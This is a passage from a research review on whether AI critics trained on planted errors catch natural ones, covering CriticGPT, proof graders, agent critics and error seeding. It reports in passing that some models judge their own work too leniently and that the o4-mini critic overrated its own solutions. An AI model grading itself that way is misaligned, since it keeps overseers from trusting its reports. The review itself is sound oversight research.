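A fourfold difference is encouraging, and it involves natural errors that at least one person had missed, but it has several possible explanations. The critic may have picked out worse answers than average, so that any second reader would have marked more of them down. Its critiques may have shown reviewers flaws they would otherwise have missed, or led some reviewers to mark down answers that were fine. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a critic's invented problems. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving the answers that the critic faulted to two groups of reviewers, one with the critiques and one without, and having an expert settle the disagreements.

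The 24% is also closer to a measure of precision than of recall. Suppose 600 of 10,000 "flawless" answers contain a serious problem, and a critic is right about 24% of the answers it faults. It would find 120 of the problems, or a fifth, if it faulted 500 answers, and 480, or four fifths, if it faulted 2,000. McAleese and colleagues report that the critic found hundreds of errors, but not what share of all the errors that was.

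### What the critic missed

CriticGPT's focus on the planted kinds of bug was clearest before the researchers added the search procedure. With reinforcement learning alone, the critic raised fewer false alarms, but it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs because it had stopped mentioning many kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones. The paper does not list those kinds. It also suggests that the critic may have been less thorough because ChatGPT had received more data and computing power in training.

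The search procedure forces the critic to make more comments than it otherwise would and keeps the best. This made the critic more thorough on both planted and natural bugs. The improvement on natural bugs suggests that the critic could still detect some of the errors it had stopped reporting, so training may have changed its threshold for commenting more than its ability to detect them. A developer can lower that threshold, but the critic will then raise more false alarms.

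False alarms were already common. CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT but many more than the contractors did, and McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate quite high. In its critique of the "/safedir" function, CriticGPT correctly identified the insecure path test, but it also flagged that the function opened files only for reading and that printing an error message might expose sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's caption that the critique overstates the severity of these other issues.

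Contractors who edited the critic's comments produced fewer false alarms than the critic alone. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing bad complaints. Their critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than the critic's, so the share of flaws a team found depended largely on the critic.

The least favourable experiment tested whether critiques lead people to the right decision. The researchers collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition-style programming problems. In each pair, one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. A contractor had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code, and some contractors also saw a critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference to how often contractors chose correctly.

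This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the others. The failing programs contained natural errors, the tests identified them without anyone having to notice a bug, and the outcome was a right or wrong decision instead of a preference. The researchers suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic. ChatGPT only occasionally solved them, so the researchers had sampled a great many solutions to find one that passed, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. The result shows that this critic did not help people with problems near the limit of the model's own ability. A later critic with more computing power might have done better, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

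None of these experiments tested whether using a critic led to a better ChatGPT, which was OpenAI's ultimate goal. That would have required training two versions of the model, one on ratings made with a critic's help and one on ratings made without it, and the researchers considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own into the ratings.

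### Natural bugs that somebody had already caught

A less obvious limitation is that the set of natural bugs contains only bugs that a person noticed. The researchers built it from programs that a rater had given a low score while pointing out a clear problem, so it excludes natural bugs that people miss.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between critics. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 bugs and its raters notice 60 of them.

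| | Catches among the 60 noticed bugs | Catches among the 40 missed bugs | Score on a test of noticed bugs | Recall on all 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 54 | 8 | 90% | 62% |
| Critic B | 42 | 28 | 70% | 70% |

Critic A scores much higher on a test made of bugs that people noticed, but Critic B finds more bugs overall and more than three times as many of the bugs that people miss, so it would be far more useful to someone who already has human raters.

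The researchers found that contractors' critiques were more often complete for the natural bugs than for the planted ones, and that the natural bugs were less severe. These differences reflect the selection. Because the natural set consists of bugs that people are good at finding, the 63% preference over contractors is probably conservative, but it also provides little evidence about bugs that people are bad at finding.

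Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors that remain after training on human ratings resemble those that people don't spot. If so, a test built from errors that people noticed covers a shrinking share of the errors that models make.

Planting bugs means the test isn't limited to errors that someone has already caught, but planted bugs differ from the errors that models make naturally. Only two of CriticGPT's tests involved natural errors that people had missed or found hard to judge. The result was favourable in the test on "flawless" answers, but the comparison group was weak. The test on competition problems had a sound answer key, and its result was unfavourable.

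### Later tests with stronger models

OpenAI later built a critic that programmers use in their daily work. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT was given one short program at a time, whereas their reviewer, built on the GPT-5 family, can search a whole codebase and run the code. A GPT-5 model with these abilities caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one given only the proposed change, and training it specifically for code review improved the results further. They don't say whether this training included planted bugs.

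When the reviewer leaves a comment at OpenAI, the programmer changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of usefulness than a preference between critiques, because programmers have little reason to act on complaints they consider worthless. But it doesn't measure correctness, since a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion to get the review finished. The separate test of recall has a selection effect slightly different from CriticGPT's. It consists of comments that an earlier reviewing model made and people then confirmed, so it can't show whether the new reviewer finds bugs that both people and the older model missed.

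*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading general models and two commercial reviewing tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because they often missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by removing information from a paper rather than adding a mistake. The 2022 critic often pointed out missing content, but it could compare the summary with the full text, whereas a reviewer who sees only the altered paper has to know what should be there. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the systems may have raised a great many of them in catching those 93 errors, and the paper does not establish how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

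In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who answered exam questions themselves did worse than an AI model, but people who criticised the model's answers did better than the model. On one set of mathematics questions, the model scored 46%, people criticising its answers scored 53%, and people judging earlier critiques scored 56%. This supports the assumption behind CriticGPT that people can judge a critique of work they could not have produced, at least for exam questions with known answers.

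In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people who had help from a model were more likely to repeat its mistakes. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, with and without help from a recent model. Groups of three people without help correctly answered about 37% of the questions that the model got wrong. With help, that dropped to between 21 and 22%, even though one of the two kinds of help raised overall accuracy. The help consisted of suggested answers and partly completed subtasks, not critiques, and the researchers do not claim that it caused the whole difference. A critique may be safer than a suggested answer because it invites people to disagree with the work. But if the critic shares the blind spots of the model that did the work, people who rely on it could become less likely to notice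 the errors it misses.

None of these later studies repeats the main 2024 comparison, which tested critics trained with and without human-planted bugs on the same natural errors. In these experiments, the evidence that such training helps with natural errors therefore comes from only one generation of models and depends on GPT-4's scoring.

### Which human limits the experiments tested

McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the contractors' shortfall against the critics to a combination of short reviews, unfamiliar software libraries and planted bugs that were hard to spot. The study therefore mainly tested raters who lacked time or attention and raters who lacked knowledge that someone else has. On the competition problems, people had too little time and couldn't run the code, and the critic didn't help.

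The study tested only flaws that people could confirm, not questions that no expert can settle. Contractors knew about each planted bug because they had made it, raters had already pointed out each natural one, and reviewers could confirm the problems in "flawless" answers once they had read the critique. Training also required contractors to rank good complaints above bad ones. Except for the bug they had planted themselves, they could judge complaints only as well as their own knowledge allowed.

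## Experiments on transfer from machine-planted errors to natural ones

Programs and language models can plant errors far faster than CriticGPT's contractors did. This speed helps only if a critic trained on machine-planted errors also catches natural ones. Experiments on this have produced very different results.

### Bug detectors that needed real bugs

Before CriticGPT existed, software researchers had found that bug detectors with over 90% accuracy on planted bugs did poorly on real software, where fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. Jingxuan He and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second phase of training on real bugs.

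The second phase trained the detector on real bugs and also made bugs as rare as they are in real code. To separate the effects of these two changes, He and colleagues trained another detector whose second phase had equally rare bugs, all of them planted. The table shows how the detectors did on real code for two types of bug, a wrong variable and a wrong operator (such as "<" in place of "<=").

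| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

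After a second phase of training with rare planted bugs, the detector's warnings were right more often, but it caught only 6% of the real bugs. When that phase used real bugs at the same rarity instead, precision nearly doubled, and recall on wrong operators rose to 44%. The detector therefore learned something from real bugs that it did not learn from more planted ones.

The full method only partly solved the problem. It caught 14% of the real wrong-variable bugs, while the detector trained only on planted bugs caught 35%, though about 97 of every 100 programs that detector flagged were fine. He and colleagues also ran the full method on new software projects and checked 100 warnings of each type by hand. Of the warnings about wrong variables, 50 pointed to real bugs and 10 to poor coding practice. Of the warnings about function arguments in the wrong order, 80 were false alarms.

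Unfamiliar types of bug can't explain the original failure. To find real bugs, He and colleagues searched project histories for changes that fitted a set of bug-planting rules, so the real bugs were of the same broad types as the planted ones. But bugs of the same type can still differ a great deal, and the study did not measure how often the planting program would have produced the exact bugs found in real code.

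### Failure on errors that the planting program could reproduce

Wu and colleagues measured this transfer in models that look for errors in their own working. They tested three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

For each task, the researchers trained two versions of every model, one on only correct solutions and the other on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. After each planted error, the training text continued with "Ah! I made a mistake" and then gave the correct step. They trained the model to write the admission and the correction, but not the error itself.

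To decide what to plant, they read through multiplication mistakes made by models that had learned only from correct solutions. They then wrote a program that plants six types of error:

- a wrong carry in an addition;
- a result that is off by a random amount of up to 10;
- a result that is off by a random amount of up to 100;
- one digit replaced by any other digit;
- one digit replaced by another within 2 of it;
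- two neighbouring digits replaced by random ones.

Half of the errors that the program planted in additions were wrong carries. The program followed fixed rules, whereas the constructor in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) learns to produce errors that the model it trains will miss.

The researchers then checked how well this recipe matched the models' natural errors. For each model, they took 100 multiplication solutions containing a mistake, cut each one off just before the first wrong step, and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. These included the model's exact error in 95% of cases for Qwen, 99% for Gemma and 96% for Llama. In 70% of Qwen's cases, the exact error made up more than 15% of the generated versions.

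To test whether the trained model could recognize errors, Wu and colleagues gave it solutions that stopped right after the first error and let it continue. Some of the errors were planted. The others were natural errors made by the version trained only on correct solutions, so these were not strictly the trained model's own.

Gemma recognised 83% of the planted multiplication errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen recognised all the planted multiplication errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones. In Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. Training on planted errors raised the models' final accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not raise it for Gemma.

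Gemma's multiplication result is the clearest evidence that covering the right types of error isn't enough, because the program could reproduce 99% of the natural errors sampled from that model. The larger fall on Sudoku is harder to interpret because the researchers measured this overlap only for multiplication. In Sudoku, they planted moves that broke a rule and legal moves that the board did not yet force. The study defines every wrong move as one of these two types, but the planted moves may have differed from the natural ones in other ways.

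Coverage still mattered. When the researchers planted only the Sudoku moves that broke a rule, the models didn't learn to correct errors at all.

### Planted mistakes in mathematical proofs

An experiment on mathematical proofs gave a much more hopeful result. A single researcher had GPT-4.1 plant subtle mistakes in 2,000 proofs from ProofWiki, an online collection, and then used reinforcement learning to train four models to detect them: OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and three open models, Qwen 3 (8 and 30 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). GPT-4.1 is weaker at mathematics than o4-mini, so the experiment also tested whether errors planted by a weaker model can train a stronger critic.

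Each model read a proof and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the proof was correct. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between this confidence and the right answer. For a proof with a planted mistake, for example, a confidence of 30% earned a reward of 0.7.

The test consisted of solutions that leading models had written for two 2025 competitions, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The flaws in these solutions were natural, and experts had marked each solution out of 7. The training set contained no IMO problems. The researcher converted each critic's confidence into a mark and compared it with the experts' mark.

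On the USAMO, the trained o4-mini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 5.9 points out of 42. This was 46% less than before training, which implies an earlier error of about 11 points. The trained o4-mini also came closer to the experts than o3, a stronger OpenAI model without this training. On the IMO, training again improved o4-mini, but o3 did better.

The open models barely improved at grading the competition solutions, even though they had learned to detect the planted mistakes. The smaller Qwen model's reward on held-out planted proofs rose by 23%, compared with 13% for o4-mini, but its agreement with the experts hardly changed. The larger Qwen model's grading error on the USAMO solutions fell by only 1.8%.

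A good score on planted errors therefore does not show that the skill will transfer. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a simple classification problem. Adding real examples with reversed labels to the synthetic training data produced a classifier that was almost as accurate as possible on synthetic data but close to the worst case on real data. A less contrived test gradually increased the distance between the synthetic and real data. At one distance, some training runs did as well as possible on real data while others did no better than guessing.

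o4-mini might also have moved closer to the experts' marks just by becoming harsher, if most of the solutions deserved low marks. The researcher doubted this because the open models would presumably have learned to be harsher too. A second test gives a better reason to doubt it. The trained critic picked the solution it judged best out of four for each USAMO problem, which raised o3's score by 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 46%. Picking with the untrained o4-mini lowered scores. Subtracting the same amount from every mark wouldn't change which solution came first, so the trained critic either became better at telling solutions apart or chose well by chance.

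The results could be due to luck, because each competition has only six problems and one lucky choice can add as many as 7 points to a score out of 42. The researcher also trained only on proofs that GPT-4.1 had rated 2 out of 5 for difficulty, because early experiments suggested that these helped most. If those experiments used the same competition solutions, the final results are somewhat inflated.

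The trained critic generally graded stronger models' solutions less accurately, probably because those solutions were more complex and had fewer obvious errors. It also seemed to overrate solutions by OpenAI's o-series models, especially o4-mini itself. Both weaknesses matter for scalable oversight, where critics would have to check the strongest models' work. The experiment suggests that a critic can learn to approximate expert judgement without expert-labelled training data. But its results depend on expert marks, so they don't show whether a critic can judge questions that no expert can settle.

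### Later tests on separate critics

Wu and colleagues studied an unusual kind of critic: models that interrupt their own calculations. Researchers have since trained separate critics on machine-planted errors and tested them on natural ones.

In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter critic for AI agents that operate phones, websites and desktop computers. The critic reads the goal, the previous actions, a screenshot and the proposed next action, then judges whether that action is right. A program made about 150,000 wrong actions by altering correct ones. The altered action might be typing text before clicking on the text box, clicking on the wrong button, or stopping before the task was finished.

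The test used 738 actions that a model had proposed while attempting real tasks, and people judged whether each was right. The critic's accuracy rose from 58% before training to 63% after supervised training and 68% after reinforcement learning on the same data. GPT-5 also scored 68%. Training on planted errors clearly helped the critic judge natural ones, but it still misjudged about a third of the actions, so it isn't reliable enough to use without other checks.

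Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*. They trained a critic with four billion parameters to notice when an answer misquotes or omits values from a table. They trained one version on natural errors by a single model, and another on four types of error planted by a program. The version trained on planted errors improved most on answers that came from the same model as its training data or were about the same set of tables. On financial tables and on answers by Llama 4 Scout, it did worse than before training.

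The version trained on natural errors improved in every setting. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 69.5% to 78.2%. This comparison somewhat favours training on natural errors, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled both the natural training errors and the test data. A critic could score higher by learning that model's labelling patterns as well as by learning to find errors.

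*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* describes a harder kind of transfer, from formal logic to mathematics. A program planted an error in a chain of logical steps, used a symbolic prover to check that the wrong step didn't follow from the earlier ones, and recalculated the later steps to carry the mistake through. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter process reward model on these examples and tested it on mathematics solutions.

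The model's average F1 score was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The relative gains are large, but from a very low start, and some of the improvement may have come from learning the form of the task. The model still could not reliably find the first mistake in a mathematics solution. According to the paper, its fixed templates produce a limited variety of errors.

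### Explanations that experiments have tested

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot show which difference mattered.

| Work checked | Critic | Training | Source of the natural test errors | Flawed share of training examples | Result on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (2022) | Small code model | Supervised | Human programmers | Half, then about 1% or less | Poor until training included real bugs |
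| Arithmetic and Sudoku | 1–1.5 billion parameters | Supervised | A close relative of the critic | 20% | Mostly poor |
| Proofs | o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | Leading models, including o4-mini | Not reported | Large gain on a small test |
| Proofs | Open models, 8–70 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | Leading models | Not reported | Almost no gain |
| Screen actions | 7 billion parameters | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | The model from which the critic was built | About half | Moderate gain |
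| Tables | 4 billion parameters | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Three other models | Not reported for planted errors | Gains near the training data, losses further away |

Researchers have tested some possible causes of poor transfer within a single experiment. Wu and colleagues' matching check shows that missing error types don't fully explain it. Gaps in coverage can still do harm, though. CriticGPT, for example, stopped mentioning errors that were rare among its planted bugs.

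Wu and colleagues also suspected that the models missed natural errors because checking a multiplication step is as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku, where a wrong move is easy to check against the rules. The models were still poor at recognizing natural errors, so difficulty of checking can't be the main cause in these models. Making the models' output more random didn't close the gap. Giving more weight to the admissions and corrections during Qwen's multiplication training made little difference either.

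The share of flawed examples explains many false alarms. In He and colleagues' experiments, making bugs realistically rare in the second phase of training improved a combined measure of precision and recall from 7 to 21 for wrong variables and from 20 to 40 for wrong operators. But rarity can't explain the fall in recognition that Wu and colleagues found. Every solution in their tests stopped just after an error, planted or natural, so errors were equally common in both tests. Their study did not count false alarms on correct steps.

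Clues unrelated to the flaw can also make transfer look better than it is. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) had language models write 4,275 pairs of buggy and repaired Java functions, modelled on 170 real pairs. They trained two small code models on the generated pairs, then tested whether the models could identify the buggy version in real pairs. The models were right 70% and 75% of the time, which looks like successful transfer.

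However, repairs usually make a function longer because they add checks. A rule that called the shorter version buggy was right about 85% of the time. On the 36 real pairs in which the repair added no length, the two trained models did no better than chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in over 94% of the same pairs, so a strong model could tell the versions apart without the added length as a clue.

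Eslamloo and Roy also tested detectors on one function at a time. Detectors trained on generated examples did only slightly better than guessing, but so did detectors trained on real ones. Their scores were 0.55 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A critic may therefore do poorly on natural errors because the work it is shown contains too little information to reveal the flaw, rather than because transfer failed. Distinguishing these causes requires a comparison with training on real errors.

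### Explanations that are still guesses

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors depend on their context. A program plants errors at random places, including many steps that the model usually gets right, while natural errors occur at the steps it gets wrong. Suppose a model checks each step by redoing it, and that it gets 90% of randomly chosen steps right but repeats its earlier mistakes 80% of the time. It would catch 90% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, even if every natural error also appeared in its training.

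These figures are invented, but the result is close to Gemma's. Qwen fits the account less well, because its output often acknowledged a multiplication mistake and then repeated the same wrong line. A model that had found the mistake by redoing the step should have had a different answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to calculate and to check through separate mechanisms, without learning to use the check to change the calculation. They did not examine the models' internals to test this.

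If shared mistakes are the problem, critics should do better on other models' work than on their own. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports something similar. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, and it judged its own work less rigorously than a separate verifier did. Its developers responded by rewarding the model for reporting its own errors. The o4-mini critic's leniency towards its own solutions is also consistent with this explanation.

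Other results don't fit. In *OS-Oracle*, training on planted errors helped even though the test actions came from the same model that the researchers had turned into a critic. In the table experiment, the critic did worst on answers from an unfamiliar kind of model. Familiarity with a model's style may help a critic, although sharing that model's misunderstandings hurts it. None of these experiments separated these two effects.

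How an error arises may also matter. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. Models trained to repair these bugs did 2% better than models trained on other bug datasets, with less than half as many examples. This supports the idea that models can learn something from accidental errors that they don't learn from deliberate ones, but these models were trained to repair known bugs, which is a different task from noticing them.

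Another plausible explanation for the ProofWiki result is that o4-mini was a stronger model to start with. The researcher guesses that it had already learned habits such as checking its own steps and going back, and that a little further training led it to use them when grading. The open models may have learned fewer such habits. The researcher could not check this explanation because OpenAI does not show o4-mini's full reasoning.

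Small models can learn to judge proofs under other conditions. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 20,900 proofs. Most were attempts or rewrites by language models, with whatever errors those models happened to make. Each label was a verdict that three language models agreed on, and people checked samples. Accuracy on a human-labelled test rose by 5 points for the smallest model and 10 for the largest.

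That experiment had ten times as many proofs as the ProofWiki one and ran for more than 300 training steps, compared with 55 for the open models in the ProofWiki experiment. The ProofWiki experiment also trained o4-mini and the open models on different systems. OpenAI's service worked for o4-mini without adjustment, but the researcher needed about 15 attempts to get good results with the open models. The open models' failure to transfer may therefore be due to too little training or to the planted errors, rather than to a lack of ability.

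Wu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning succeeds where their method failed because it lets a model learn from its own errors, but they did not train any models that way for comparison. Their argument also doesn't explain the ProofWiki result, in which o4-mini learned by reinforcement from proofs whose mistakes were made by GPT-4.1 rather than o4-mini. Reinforcement learning might instead help by letting a critic try its own ways of checking rather than copy a fixed response.

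*OS-Oracle* offers the closest comparison, since the researchers applied both supervised training and reinforcement learning to the same planted errors. Reinforcement learning added about 5 points, but it came after supervised training and went through the data three more times, so the extra training could account for some of the gain. In the table experiment, planted errors led to worse results on unfamiliar work even though training included reinforcement learning.

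Model strength, training method and whose work the critic checks could each help explain why transfer succeeded for o4-mini and mostly failed for the small models that Wu and colleagues trained. None of these experiments separated the three explanations by training models of several sizes on the same planted errors, using supervised and reinforcement learning separately, and then testing each model on its own mistakes and on another model's.

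## Comparisons of planted and natural errors in the same material

Developers who test a critic on planted errors usually want to know how many natural errors it will miss. Some of the transfer experiments can't measure this directly because their natural errors came from different material. For example, the critic trained on ProofWiki proofs was tested on competition problems, so its results reflect changes in both the type of error and the subject. A more direct method is to give the same reviewers a piece of work that contains both kinds of error.

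### Natural and planted bugs in 42 circuit designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and natural errors in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which engineers write in languages such as Verilog to describe digital circuits. Twelve language models each read a specification and one module, a self-contained piece of a circuit, and judged whether the module met the specification. They could not run the module. Mahmud did not train any of the models as critics, so the results concern only how well planted errors measure a reviewer's ability.

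For 42 of the designs, the benchmark has three versions of the module. One is a correct reference, and the second contains a natural bug that a Qwen2.5-Coder model made while trying to write the module correctly. The third is the reference with a single planted change, such as one operator swapped for another or an equality test reversed. Mahmud ran every version through a simulator and kept only designs where the reference passed its tests and the buggy versions failed. Simulation thus identified the natural bugs, whereas the CriticGPT study included only natural bugs that a person had noticed.

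The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct file 22% of the time when reviewing it alongside the natural bugs and 21% of the time alongside the planted ones. Because the correct file was the same both times, the similar rates suggest that a difference in strictness does not explain the gap in missed bugs.

The 504 are pairs of a model and a bug (12 models times 42 bugs). If one model misses a bug, others may well miss it too, so Mahmud's significance test, which treats the pairs as independent, makes the result look more certain than it is. Llama 3.3 70B missed nine different natural bugs. The other 19 misses could involve the same nine bugs or others, so between 9 and 28 distinct natural bugs were missed by at least one model.

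The size of the difference varied, but ten of the twelve models missed fewer planted bugs than natural ones. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one planted bug and no natural ones.

Mahmud suggests that a planted change is easier to spot because it alters one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. Some models may also have memorized the correct references, which Mahmud says may appear in their training data. A single altered symbol would stand out against a memorized reference, but a module written differently would be harder to compare with it.

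The models' recall also depended on the type of planted change. In a slightly larger set of 50 planted bugs, six of the models' ten misses involved swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The models missed 5% of those swaps, close to their miss rate for natural bugs, and less than 1% of the other planted changes. A test with more of these swaps would have given a more realistic estimate of their recall, but nobody could have known that without the natural bugs for comparison.

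The experiment had no human reviewers, and a simulator could settle every case. It therefore tests whether planted errors measure recall correctly on short modules with checkable answers, but not how a critic performs on questions that no expert can settle.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Software testers have long used planted errors to estimate how many natural errors remain in a program. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, credits the method, called error seeding, to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills at IBM. One member of a test team plants a known number of errors, and the others find as many errors as they can. If they find 70 of 100 planted errors, Mills's method assumes that they have also found 70% of the natural ones. The formula is

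estimated total of natural errors = natural errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found.

In Mahmud's experiment, the models found 476 natural bugs and 495 of the 504 planted ones, counting model-bug pairs. The estimate is

476 × 504 ÷ 495 ≈ 485.

It predicts that the models missed about 9 natural bugs (485 − 476), but they missed 28. Anyone using the method wants to know how many bugs remain, and its estimate of that number is too low by a factor of three, even though its estimate of the total, 485, is only 4% below the true figure of 504.

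The method works least well for the reviewers that catch the most planted bugs. Six models caught every planted bug, so the formula predicts that they missed no natural ones.

| Reviewers | Planted bugs missed | Natural misses predicted | Natural bugs really missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that caught every planted bug | 0 of 252 | 0 | 11 of 252 |
| Five models that missed one planted bug each | 5 of 210 | 5 | 8 of 210 |
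| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 of 42 | 3.5 | 9 of 42 |
| All twelve models | 9 of 504 | 9 | 28 of 504 |

Pfleeger notes that the estimate assumes planted errors are of the same kind and complexity as natural ones, but testers don't know what the natural errors are like until they find them. Testers can model the planted errors on records from similar projects, if they have them, but projects that seem similar may differ in unexpected ways. For AI critics, the equivalent records would be the mistakes of earlier models, which may differ from those of the model under review.

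*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports an early test of these assumptions. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran before failing. Both planted and natural errors ranged from very easy to very hard, which the researchers took as support for the two being about equally difficult to find. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so matching the types of planted and natural errors doesn't guarantee that they are equally difficult. Planted errors also occasionally corrected natural ones, which violates another of the method's assumptions, that errors don't interfere with each other.

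Pfleeger also describes a method that needs no planted errors. Two groups test the same program separately, and the overlap between their findings shows how thorough each group was. Suppose one group finds 25 errors and the other finds 30, with 15 errors in common. The first group found half of the second group's errors, so it probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 50.

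Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two critics' findings removes the worry about unrealistic planted errors, but the estimate is too low if both critics tend to miss the same things. Suppose a program has 60 easy bugs, which each critic catches 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each critic finds 58 bugs on average, and about 49 of them are the same. The estimated total is 58 × 58 ÷ 49, or about 69. Together the critics have found 67 different bugs, so by this estimate only about two remain, when 33 actually do.

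Running one critic twice would be even worse. Mahmud asked three models to review each module five times and found that all five verdicts agreed for 93 to 94% of the modules. The models' mistakes were systematic, so a second review would mostly contain the same ones.

### What counts as a bug, and what counts as catching it

Comparisons like Mahmud's depend on small numbers of misses, so a few wrong labels can change the result. Mahmud originally had 120 designs with one buggy version each, and the models appeared to miss bugs 118 times. A closer check showed that six of the "bugs" were not logic errors. Three of those six modules had correct logic but failed in the simulator because they contained explicit time delays.

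These six designs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. All twelve models had rightly accepted one of the six as correct. Before the check, most models also seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs written by one model. This weakness disappeared once Mahmud removed the faulty labels.

Mahmud left the six designs out of the main results, including the comparison with planted bugs. Keeping them would have made natural bugs look even harder to find. Other mislabelled designs may remain because the tests don't cover every input, and a single one could add up to a dozen false misses. Natural errors therefore need to be labelled as carefully as planted ones. Labelling with a simulator doesn't depend on what people notice, but it introduces its own mistakes.

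A reviewer can also reject a buggy module for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that used the wrong kind of reset, but neither mentioned the reset. Both objected instead to a line that was legal. Their verdicts count as correct, but their criticism would have been of little use to a programmer.

Mahmud audited the explanations for all 114 remaining designs, which include 17 bugs that engineers had planted by hand. Two language models judged each explanation, a third settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models labelled false. The reviewers accepted a buggy module 59 times out of 1,368, but they failed to identify the real defect 134 times. The audit didn't cover the single-change planted bugs, so it is unknown whether the gap between planted and natural bugs would be larger or smaller if reviewers had to identify the real defect.

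High recall can also come from rejecting too much. GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the bugs in the 114 designs, but it also rejected 59% of the correct modules. When Mahmud told it to trace the circuit's behaviour and give its reasons before its verdict, it rejected only 19% of the correct modules but missed 9% of the bugs. Its overall accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Some of its earlier recall evidently came from a general tendency to reject modules. A reviewer with that tendency catches most errors of either kind, which makes planted and natural errors look more alike than they are.

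### Mutation testing and real faults

Software engineers have studied the relation between planted and real errors most thoroughly in mutation testing, a method for judging a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small change, such as a "+" replaced by a "−". It runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is killed if a test exposes the change, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

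The method relies on two ideas from the 1970s. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes can represent their mistakes. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to detect simple errors will also detect most complex ones. Researchers say a mutant is coupled to a real fault if the tests that detect the mutant also detect the fault.

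The evidence for mutation testing is fairly good. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) summarises the main results for ordinary software. Just and co-authors (2014) found a significant correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults in several Java projects. Petrović and co-authors (2021) reported that tests written to kill mutants at Google also caught real bugs. Laurent and co-authors (2022) found high rates of coupling between mutants and real faults in a larger set of Java bugs.

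Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, made one of the earliest direct comparisons of planted and real faults. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each of eight C programs. One program, written at the European Space Agency, had 38 known real faults. On average, the test sets caught 77% of those faults and 75% of the program's mutants (copies with a planted fault), a difference too small to matter in practice.

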